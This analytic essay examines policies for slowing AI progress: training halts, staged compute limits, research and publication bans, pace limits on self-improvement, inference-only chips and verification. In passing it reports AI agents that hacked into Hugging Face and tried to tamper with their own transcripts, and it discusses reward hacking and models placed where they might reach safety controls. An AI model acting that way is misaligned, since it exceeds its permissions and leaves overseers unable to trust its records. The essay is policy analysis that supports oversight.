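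This is a good reply to the claim that any overhang makes a pause harmful, but it is less reassuring for a training halt that has lasted several years. The chips would already be in data centres, and companies would have had years to prepare a large run, so they could start soon after the limit was lifted. Using the whole overhang might take several rounds of training, but the first could use a large part of it.

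The essay also points out that delay is a halt's direct effect, while preventing a jump is an indirect benefit of not halting. Its author would assume by default that the direct effect is larger. That seems reasonable when the halt is long compared with the time AI would otherwise take to become dangerous. It seems much less reasonable for a short halt, which adds little time and can still end with several months' progress arriving at once.

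### Why the first run is hard to predict

Before a frontier run, developers usually have a recent run of nearly the same size to learn from. In the worked example, the first run after a five-year halt would be 98 times as large as any before it. If the previous record was 10^26 FLOP, the new run would be close to 10^28. Developers would rely on much smaller runs to predict the effect of every method they had invented during the halt.

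Small errors in those predictions could compound. Suppose researchers found ten methods during the halt, and each gave a 1.73-fold gain in permitted runs. If the gains multiply, they make up the full factor of 243. If each gain were 20% larger in the larger run than in the permitted ones, the combined gain would be about 1,500. If each were 20% smaller, it would be about 26.

The errors would partly cancel if they were unrelated, but they might well share a cause. Methods that researchers chose because they did well in small runs could all help less in a large one, as some data filters seem to. Several scale-dependent methods could instead produce most of their gains at the same time. In the example, the difference between the high and low results equals about a year and a half of ordinary progress.

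The run could also fail. Training might become unstable at the new size, or a fault too rare to notice on a smaller cluster might keep interrupting the work. Some of the engineers who knew how to fix such problems would have moved to other jobs. A failed run would delay the jump by months, which might help, but it would make the timing even harder for governments to predict.

Safety tests have the same problem as capability forecasts. Even if evaluators confirmed that a safeguard worked on every permitted model, they might still not know whether it would work on one with thousands of times the effective compute. They would need to prepare for a model much more capable than the developer predicted.

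### Raising the limit in stages

Governments could avoid much of the jump by raising the limit gradually. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance how a ceiling on training compute will end, and suggests either raising the ceiling over time or switching to safety audits of each large run. Governments could combine the two by making each increase depend on the results of tests at the previous level.

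Suppose the limit starts at the size of the old frontier run and triples every six months. That gives developers about three months for a training run and evaluators another three to test the result. The limit rises ninefold a year, so if algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 27-fold a year. On a log scale, this is about 20% faster than ordinary progress of 15-fold a year, but far slower than making 3.7 years of progress in a single run.

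The first permitted run could still produce a large jump if the halt had kept runs well below the old frontier, because developers would suddenly be able to use the stored algorithmic gains at a scale they hadn't reached for years. A government could prevent this by starting the increases from the lower limit. If that limit was a hundredth of the old record, getting back to the record would take a little over two more years of tripling.

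Staged increases also make the effects of new methods easier to predict. After each step, developers can compare a model's performance with their forecast and adjust the forecast for the next step. If a method improves performance much more at ten times the scale, evaluators find out before anyone uses it at a hundred times the scale. Without a halt, developers would have gained much the same experience from intermediate runs, but over a longer period.

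But a staged plan would have to stay in place for years. In the example, available computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while the limit rises ninefold a year, so the limit would still hold developers back for about three and a half years. Companies with unused computing power would press for faster increases throughout. Algorithms would also improve between steps, and if automated research made them 9 times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year under the same schedule. The body in charge would therefore have to base each increase on the measured capabilities of the previous step's models as well as on FLOP.

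A limit might also disappear before governments could carry out such a plan. AI Impacts lists ways this could happen, including a court ruling, a repeal, an expiry date that nobody extends, and alarm at a rival's progress. Companies might also find a way to evade the rules. In most of these cases, governments would no longer have the power to slow the jump when it came.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises Kokotajlo's plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The agreement would slow AI progress instead of stopping it, keeping it closer to its historical pace and reaching superintelligence around 2040. To limit the damage if the agreement collapsed, the plan would destroy computing power built since the agreement began, for example with kill switches that the rival country controls.

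Both countries would have to trust that the switches worked and that the other side wouldn't use them without cause. Even then, the switches would remove only the hardware overhang, since researchers would still know the better algorithms. In the five-year example, destroying the new chips would reduce the jump from 3.7 years to 2.0 years.

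## Can algorithm research itself be limited?

Governments could probably slow algorithm research that people do in the open, but would find it much harder to limit research by AI agents inside a company. Proposals would ban research on particular subjects, restrict publication, or limit the pace of progress. Limits on pace may be the most practical, because a rule about when a developer can use a new model is easier to write than a rule about which ideas are dangerous. But someone inside the company would have to check compliance, and nobody has settled how to measure the pace.

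### Banning research by subject

MIRI's draft treaty restricts algorithm research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway because a limit on computation alone would let capabilities rise through better algorithms. They also worry that a big advance in how models use inference or fine-tuning could come with little warning, and that an approach other than deep learning might need so little computation that limits on training runs would be useless.

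The treaty's article numbers differ between versions. This section uses Article VIII as it appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The article lists five restricted subjects. Two of them concern chips and share a row in the table below.

| Restricted research | How it could weaken the treaty |
|---|---|
| Better methods for making frontier models, or more efficient ways to develop or use AI | Permitted training runs produce more capable models |
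| Training across scattered sites or on consumer hardware | Inspectors can't find the training |
| Approaches to AI beyond machine learning | Dangerous AI might need far less computation |
| Better design or manufacture of AI chips | A small number of chips can do more |

A division of the treaty's international agency, with a representative from each country, would classify all restricted research as controlled or banned. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent banned research entirely, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could also change the definitions in response to new conditions or a researcher's request.

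The article therefore leaves the hardest decision, which research to ban, to officials. The first row of the table, read literally, covers even a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for AI with a specific use, such as driving a car. They expect the rules to be somewhat broad within AI but do negligible damage outside it.

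Exceptions for specific uses would be hard to keep narrow, because methods spread from one use to another. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, so a rule that allowed translation research in 2017 would have allowed the most valuable algorithm of the decade. Officials could instead ban any method that works well when applied to an unrelated field. That rule would have covered the Transformer, but only after people had invented it and tried it elsewhere.

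Definitions also go out of date. A footnote to the article gives the example of AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016 that played the board game Go. Its development doesn't fit neatly into pretraining, post-training and inference. Rules written for today's methods similarly might not cover the next approach. The division therefore needs its power to change definitions, but that power also makes it harder for researchers to know what will be legal next year.

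### Checking a ban when AI does the research

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to banned research, and their plan for catching it focuses mostly on those people. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of restricted research.

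Limiting algorithm research by humans is manageable. If 20,000 people had the necessary skills, about a hundred full-time interviewers could interview each of them for one day every year. A secret project would also need many of these people, and any of them might report it.

Using AI agents to do the research would weaken both checks. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 researchers then has a 99% chance of being reported within the year. If AI agents do the research and ten people direct them, the chance falls to about 10%. The agents may also let people without the rare skills do the work, in which case inspectors could no longer rely on a short list of names.

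Checking that training runs use only approved methods depends less on who does the research, because inspectors examine the runs. This should catch a developer who uses a new algorithm in a monitored run, if the inspectors can recognise it as new. But it wouldn't catch a country that saved its discoveries until it left the treaty, and it does little about better scaffolds, which need no training.

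The treaty's limits on chips would not prevent the experiments either. Anyone could own 16 H100 chips without monitoring. By Scher and colleagues' figures, those chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, enough to repeat all the training in the original Transformer paper 12,500 times. The owner could get ideas and code from an existing model, unless governments also controlled what people use those models for.

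Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They want to stop AI development before any system can substantially automate AI research. After that point, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training, using more invasive measures. A halt triggered by automated research would begin in the situation they hope to avoid. Their ban on research could still slow human researchers and deter companies that want to obey the law, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted to cheat.

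Unlike human researchers, AI agents leave a written record of their work. A developer could let inspectors search those records for banned research. The records would have to be complete and accurate, but Chan and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

### Restricting publication

Another approach is to let some research continue but stop the results from spreading. A commenter argues for this in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out Kokotajlo's plan for a slower, verified path to superintelligence. The plan would make research ideas public. The commenter objects that if researchers can communicate freely, someone may discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, and limits on giant data centres would then no longer help.

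Under the commenter's proposal, only people with a security clearance could work with advanced AI knowledge, and sharing it without permission would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The commenter expects this to slow AI research drastically and considers that the main benefit.

The US government has limited research before. The commenter points out that since the Second World War it has restricted what experts may publish or teach about sensitive military uses of radar, and that it controls knowledge of nuclear weapons even more strictly. The Invention Secrecy Act also lets the government keep a patent application secret. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders for inventions related to cryptography.

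These cases show that a government can restrict technical knowledge for decades, but the purpose was to keep it from foreign powers, not to slow the field. The commenter acknowledges the difference and uses radar only as evidence that restrictions are feasible. Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent, since strong encryption became an ordinary part of phones and web browsers despite the secrecy orders. Like encryption, an AI algorithm is easy to copy, and anyone with suitable computers can use it, whereas building a nuclear weapon requires material that is very hard to make as well as knowledge.

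Secrecy would slow progress more if companies are discovering different things. Suppose five companies each discover a different method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 in a year. If they publish, each company can combine all five methods for a gain of up to 7.6, rather than only the 1.5 from its own. But if all five find the same method, secrecy makes no difference. Automated research would probably reduce the effect of secrecy, because a company with millions of agents could rediscover much of what its competitors had found.

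The commenter observes that most advances in AI so far came from researchers who shared their ideas freely. Google, for example, published the Transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic then built on it. This is good evidence that a publication ban would have slowed the field in 2017, but weaker evidence that one would slow today's leading companies, which already keep many of their methods secret. A new ban would mostly affect universities, companies that release open models, and anyone who learns from them.

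Several replies in the thread dispute whether secrecy is necessary or wise. One says that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another questions whether a small laboratory could reach superintelligence with little computation, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a leaked idea is much less dangerous while large training runs remain forbidden. However, the evidence on scale-dependence comes mostly from pretraining, so it is less reassuring about a new approach or about methods that improve existing models.

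Another reply warns that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and the evidence that a system is safe. Barnett, for example, could estimate the compute used to develop 36 innovations only because Meta and DeepSeek had published details of their training. Under a publication ban, outsiders would know less about how fast algorithms were improving, and governments would have fewer independent experts to consult. The commenter answers that the public already has enough information to recognise the danger. But people who agree that AI is dangerous still need evidence to decide how long a halt should last, or whether a safeguard works.

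Secrecy also creates a problem between the governments that share the secret. If the United States and China place inspectors in each other's laboratories, both will learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. One commenter asks what would then stop either government from running it in a secret facility. The commenter still prefers two governments with the algorithm to a world in which everyone has it, but even then puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. By this account, secrecy mainly delays the discovery and does little to keep an agreement stable afterward.

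### A speed limit on self-improvement

Limits on pace don't require officials to decide which ideas are too dangerous. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei also suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as part of global safety discussions.

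His model for the speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The better comparison may be the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

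By November, Amodei had a more specific proposal. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The waiting period is easier to check than a rate of improvement, because an inspector inside the company needs to know only when training ended and what the model has worked on since.

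Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the level of AI he fears. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

The actual delay would be shorter, because the company's older models could keep working in the meantime. If the wait lasts w days, and research with the new model is s times as fast as with the old one, the old model does w/s days' worth of the new model's work during the wait. The company therefore loses:

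delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each generation doubled the speed of research, six 14-day waits would delay Anthropic by about six weeks in total, and six 90-day waits would delay it by nine months. The delay would be shorter if the company would have spent part of each wait testing the model anyway. So the 14-day wait does very little now, as Häggström says, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei may lengthen it over time.

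A longer wait could still prevent runaway growth, the most extreme outcome. Ord showed that such growth requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, which a fixed waiting period prevents. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year to each help build the next, however fast research became, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. The rule has little effect when progress is gradual, but much more when AI is speeding up research dramatically and limits matter most.

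Companies could weaken the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, so that no model was "much more capable" than the one before it. They could also keep improving scaffolds and inference software without finishing a new model. An agency would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait, including gains from the software around the model.

A waiting period also wouldn't substitute for a training halt. It delays the use of new models, but developers could still use older ones to search for better algorithms. During a halt on frontier training, few new models might be capable enough to trigger the wait, so it would have most effect before or after the halt.

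### How could anyone measure the pace?

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Ho, Denain and colleagues built a scale from benchmark scores, on which the best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year. If a government capped improvement on this scale at half that pace, the best models could improve over two years by as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5.

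Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists. If a company trained a model that was 0.55 points better in a single run, it would have to leave the model unused for two years or find a way to use only part of its ability. The company would also have a strong reason to make the model look weaker in tests. Even honest measurements are imprecise, as shown by simulations in which the scale often produced false alarms.

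A regulator would therefore want to watch the research as well as its results. Chan and colleagues would have companies report the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. They also want to know how companies divide their spending between human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. Estimates of whether progress will accelerate depend on these figures, which outside economists have had to guess.

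Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but their reports are incomplete and differ from one company to the next.

Independent evaluators inside companies can fill part of the gap. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News. A limit on pace would need this kind of figure, and this one came from outside the company. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts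 that anyone can design a mandatory risk report that an uncooperative company couldn't game.

Even with a perfect measurement, a government wouldn't know where to set the limit. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wants people to keep control by using aligned AI systems to contain misaligned ones. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

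Some proposals would limit AI capabilities instead. Amodei would let regulators block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but his essay gives no values for those thresholds, as Diario TI notes. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before AI reaches each threshold. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

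Thresholds don't require calculating a rate, and they don't restrict fast progress that is still far from dangerous. They have the same weakness as the capability cap, because a test can show that a model has crossed a threshold only after someone has trained the model. They also allow algorithm research to continue up to the threshold, so a company could already have the methods to go far beyond it.

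### Telling safety research from capability research

Nearly all these proposals exempt safety research, so someone has to decide what counts as safety research. Some cases are easy to classify. During its training delay, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work makes a model harder to steal but contributes almost nothing to training a better one.

Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, is much harder to classify. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions to one such problem than human experts did. But a company could use the same solutions to train models on tasks that no person can do or mark correctly, which would remove an important obstacle to more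 capable AI.

Work to stop models from cheating raises the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the task. Anthropic is reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the review removes such faults, the next model should be more honest. It should also be a better automated researcher, because people won't have to check its work as often. Human supervision currently limits how many agents a company can use, so this safety work could speed up research more than many improvements to algorithms would.

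The two main texts define restricted research differently. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so it depends on the researchers' purpose. MIRI's article covers changes to frontier methods that would improve capabilities or efficiency, so it depends on the effect. A company could easily satisfy a test of purpose by describing its reinforcement learning work as alignment. A test of effect is harder to evade, but it would restrict weak-to-strong training and efforts to stop cheating.

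The treaty's category of controlled research offers a reasonable compromise. Researchers could develop a safety method under supervision, but would need approval before anyone used it to train a frontier model. Officials could measure each method's compute-equivalent gain and approve those with little effect on capabilities. They would sometimes be wrong, because the gain can change with the size of the training run. They would also have to approve some useful safety methods that improve capabilities, or the restrictions would make models less safe than they could be.

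Fist and Khan's proposal to move resources from risky automated research into safety work would need the same judgements. Moving chips and researchers to a project called "safety" would achieve little if the project mainly produced a more capable model.

### Free speech and favoured companies

In the United States, a ban on research or publication would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule, so whether the doctrine is constitutional remains an open question.

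The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear data secret. Congress passed a new act in 1954, partly to create a civilian nuclear industry, which required sharing some of that data with private companies. AI already has a far larger civilian industry than nuclear energy had in 1954. A similar secrecy law for algorithms would have to cover thousands of companies and universities from the start, and much of the knowledge is already public.

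Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor training runs and track researchers. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, and argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more. That argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon without the treaty. For anyone who thinks it is decades away, the loss of liberty would come first and the benefit might never arrive. Transparency is also hard to combine with a ban on publication, because the public can't judge whether officials are restricting the right research if that research is secret.

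A limit on pace interferes much less with speech but raises competition concerns. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, which is why Amodei's plan includes a waiver. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that an industry usually acquires its own regulation. Established AI companies could help write a limit that they can comply with and new competitors can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which reduces that risk.

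Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could also let the government favour one company by slowing research at all the others. Officials could do this covertly by approving that company's research quickly while repeatedly asking its rivals for more evidence, or by classifying a rival's best method as banned.

Even a rule that treats every company alike can protect the leader. Suppose one company is ten points ahead of another on some scale of capability, and each may improve by five points a year. If both use their full allowance, the second company never catches up. A common ceiling for all companies would let it close the gap, but would also let it approach the ceiling at any speed. A waiting period would do less to protect the leader than the yearly allowance and less to permit a rush than the ceiling, because it most burdens whichever company has just made the biggest improvement.

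## Can the use of existing models for research be limited?

Governments could probably slow research by existing models considerably by limiting experiments. Stopping the models from proposing algorithms or writing code would be much harder, because ordinary customers use the same models for similar work. The most developed proposals therefore limit what chips can do, or how much computing power a company may use for research, rather than what a model may work on.

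### Agents and their experiments

An AI agent needs inference to plan a study and write the code, and it needs compute for experiments to test its ideas. A government could restrict either, but a limit on experiments would not stop some research, such as work on scaffolds and innovations like those in Barnett's catalogue that required almost no training.

The AI Futures Model's formula for research effort is C^0.40 × L^0.24, where C is experiment compute and L is research labour. It gives a rough idea of whether limiting compute or limiting labour would reduce research effort more.

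| What a government cuts by 90% | Research effort that remains |
|---|---|
| Research labour | 58% |
| Experiment compute | 40% |
| Both | 23% |

The rule applies best to moderate changes. These figures probably understate the difference for a company with millions of agents waiting for chips, because it could lose most of its agents and still keep every chip busy.

### A pause built into the chips

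In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would stop frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips factories may produce. Statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus.

Today's AI chips can both train models and run them. Training is especially demanding because every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Tens of thousands of chips therefore have to work as one system. An inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Even a company with many of these chips couldn't train a new frontier model efficiently. Manufacturers could also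 make the chips run only approved models that had passed safety tests.

The most extreme design builds a single model into the chip. Taalas, a Toronto company, sells a card called the HC1 with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into the silicon. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims the card produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200 chip, but nobody had published independent tests. The model is tiny by current standards. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would fill 125 chips.

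Few customers want a chip that can run only one model when a better model appears every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, another member of the group, make this point in Mint, where they also describe the other parts of the plan:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead.
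2. Governments take a census of existing training-capable chips and monitor their use.
3. As inference-only chips become plentiful, governments phase out the older ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
4. Some training-capable chips may remain in "scientific preserves", under international control, for research that scientists declare and carry out openly.

The plan relies on a very concentrated chip supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. The working paper considers only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm the other is doing so.

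### What the new chips leave running

A hardwired pause would restrict research more than a training halt would. A halt at 10^26 FLOP allows any number of smaller runs, but inference-only chips can't do training runs of any size. Once the older chips were gone, researchers could do most experiments and post-training only in the preserves. Holliday says that AI systems couldn't improve themselves by training new models on these chips either.

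An approved model could still propose algorithms, write the code for them and improve its own scaffold. Specialised chips would also make it cheaper to run, so there would be more copies of it. The pause would therefore make experiments scarce while increasing the supply of AI research labour, so its effect depends heavily on how easily that labour can replace experiments.

Suppose the pause cuts experiment compute to a tenth while the new chips provide ten times as many AI researchers. The formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with equal weights for the two inputs, gives these results:

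| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research input compared with before the pause |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 300% |

The low result seems most plausible for new training methods, since nobody knows whether one works until someone trains a model with it. Agents could reason about which ideas are worth testing, but untested ideas are of little use. The higher results are more plausible for scaffolds and inference software, because an approved model can test many of these improvements by running them.

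The preserves would become the main place to test new training methods, which would give governments a useful point of control. The preserves' managers would have to decide which experiments to allow, and would face the same difficulties as in banning research by subject. They would also have to decide how much to publish. Publishing results openly would help safety researchers and reassure other countries, but it would also reveal which training methods work.

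### Could it last a decade?

The paper's authors say that a pause could continue for a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A run with ten times as much compute would then need about a million of the same chips for the same time. Better algorithms would steadily reduce that number:

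| Efficiency of training | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Improves threefold a year | 4,100 | 17 |
| Improves at half that pace | 64,000 | 4,100 |
| Improves at a quarter of that pace | 250,000 | 64,000 |

Nobody could reliably find 17 chips, but 64,000 would need a large data centre and a lot of electricity. The claim that a pause could last a decade therefore depends on algorithmic progress slowing a lot, perhaps to a quarter of a pace already at the low end of published estimates. The 17-chip figure is probably too pessimistic, because so few chips would have too little memory to train a very large model quickly.

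A hardwired pause is more likely than a training halt to slow progress that much, because it also takes away most of the chips for experiments. But until governments phase out the older chips, which could take years, developers could still use them for experiments unless monitoring prevented it.

### Reserving computing power for customers

A compute budget limits how much computing power a company may use for research. Because it needs no new chips, a government could introduce it sooner than measures that do. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development, according to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

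Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how such a budget might operate. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 66% to 20%, and 51% of its compute then serves customers. The company would:

- record every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which data or model it used;
- sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers;
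- publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability work;
- have an outside auditor check the result.

Capability work includes experiments, data preparation, training and any inference that supports them. An agent that writes code for a new training method therefore uses part of the budget, whereas a training halt would not restrict it. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability work.

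In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Going from 66% to 20% is a 3.3-fold cut, which would make the explosion about 2.5 times slower if the same proportional relationship holds for smaller cuts.

That slowdown wouldn't last if the budget were a fixed percentage. If a company's computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimated rate for the world's AI capacity, then after one year under the budget it would have as much research compute as it had before the budget began. To prevent this, the percentage would have to fall every year, or the budget would have to specify an amount of compute instead of a share.

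Accurate accounting matters too. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a declared research share of 20% could really be 26%. The intelligence explosion would then be about 2.1 times slower instead of 2.5, so the budget would still achieve most of the intended slowdown.

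A government could also set the research budget to zero for a while. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a temporary pause on improving frontier models as the simplest of four options, and suggests that companies could be required to use all their compute for inference. Another of the four options is to delay the use of new models for AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an example of this option with a nine-month delay. If each new model doubles the speed of research and a company keeps using older models while it waits, a nine-month delay sets it back 4.5 months per generation, compared with 1.5 months for a 90-day delay.

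### Converting data centres and capping inference

Governments could make existing data centres unsuitable for training without waiting for new chips. Chips have to exchange far more data during training than they usually do during inference, so a device that limits the connections between them can make large-scale training impractical while leaving inference running. The AI Futures Project calls for "inference-only retrofit" kits based on this kind of control. Rodriguez and Cox's summary puts the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

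Parts of this already exist. MIRI tested AI chips and found that bandwidth limits do distinguish training from inference (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*). Amodo, a verification company, has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray of chips in a server. A prototype on a few trays is still far from equipment that rival governments would trust in hundreds of data centres. The AI Futures Project says that some work on retrofits is in progress but much more is needed.

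A retrofit is also a weaker restriction than a hardwired chip. If someone later removed the equipment, with or without permission, the data centre could train models again. And small experiments need much less communication between chips than a frontier run does, so many of them may still be possible if only bandwidth is limited.

A cap on total inference would restrict the agents themselves. A cap at 1% of OpenAI's inference would cut their work from the earlier estimate of 20 million researcher-days per day to 200,000, still far more than any company's human researchers could do. By the rule for research effort above, a hundredfold cut in labour would reduce effort to about a third. So a cap would have to be extremely strict to slow research as much as a moderate cut in experiments would.

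A cap on inference would hurt customers as much as researchers unless it applied only to a company's own use. A permanent cap on all inference is therefore unattractive, but a temporary one might be useful in an emergency. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow it down only when necessary. Unlike a kill switch, such a control wouldn't have to interrupt everything else on the system. The paper focuses mainly on the risk of a dangerous model inside the data centre, so it proposes putting the control where the model can't reach it.

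### What inference verification has to show

Chip conversions, retrofits and pauses that allow only inference all need some way to prove compliance. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as a way to establish that monitored computing power runs only inference from permitted models. An inspector might recompute a random sample of the outputs to check that they came from the declared model. The data centre's owner might instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computation was done correctly.

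Inspectors also have to know that no significant computation went undeclared. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds, at least one of which a system would have to reach for the author to be confident that verification would slow training substantially.

| Method | What it would show | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or of memory | Declared tasks occupy the chips | More than 95% of computation accounted for |
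| Memory wipes | Undeclared results can't build up over time | A wipe every few minutes |
| Recomputing outputs | Outputs contain almost nothing except the declared results | Less than 0.01% of capacity left for hidden data |

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of the three. Fithian also says the tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid. He argues that this matters less than it might seem, because hiding a frontier training run means hiding the work of more than 100,000 chips for months.

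The thresholds are based on today's algorithms. If inspectors can account for 95% of the computation in a data centre, at most 5% is left for undeclared training, and a run using that 5% would take 20 times as long as one using all the chips. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, after 2.7 years a run on 5% of the chips would take only about as long as a run on all of them takes today. Verification would have to become stricter as algorithms improved, just as a limit on training runs would have to fall.

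Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. The alternative, checking that each training run obeys an agreed limit, is technically harder but lets some training continue. A country that could verify only inference would have to forbid every training run in its monitored data centres, including harmless ones, and companies would press hard for exceptions that inspectors could not check. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later, which seems sensible as long as work on verifying training begins early.

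### Telling research from ordinary work

Even perfect inference verification would prove only that a data centre runs approved models. To tell whether a model was answering a customer's question or designing its own successor, inspectors would need to see the content of the work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how the use of existing models for research might be limited. Automatic classifiers would check every prompt, tool call and output for signs of restricted research. Companies already run classifiers to detect misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example, these take 4% of the compute, so checking for restricted research needn't take a prohibitive amount.

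Detecting restricted research accurately is a bigger problem. A bank that trains a small model to detect fraud uses much of the same code as a company that tests ideas for a frontier model. Suppose 1% of programming sessions involve restricted research, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the legitimate ones. In 10,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 198. About two thirds of the flagged sessions would be legitimate, and someone would have to read the customers' work to find out which.

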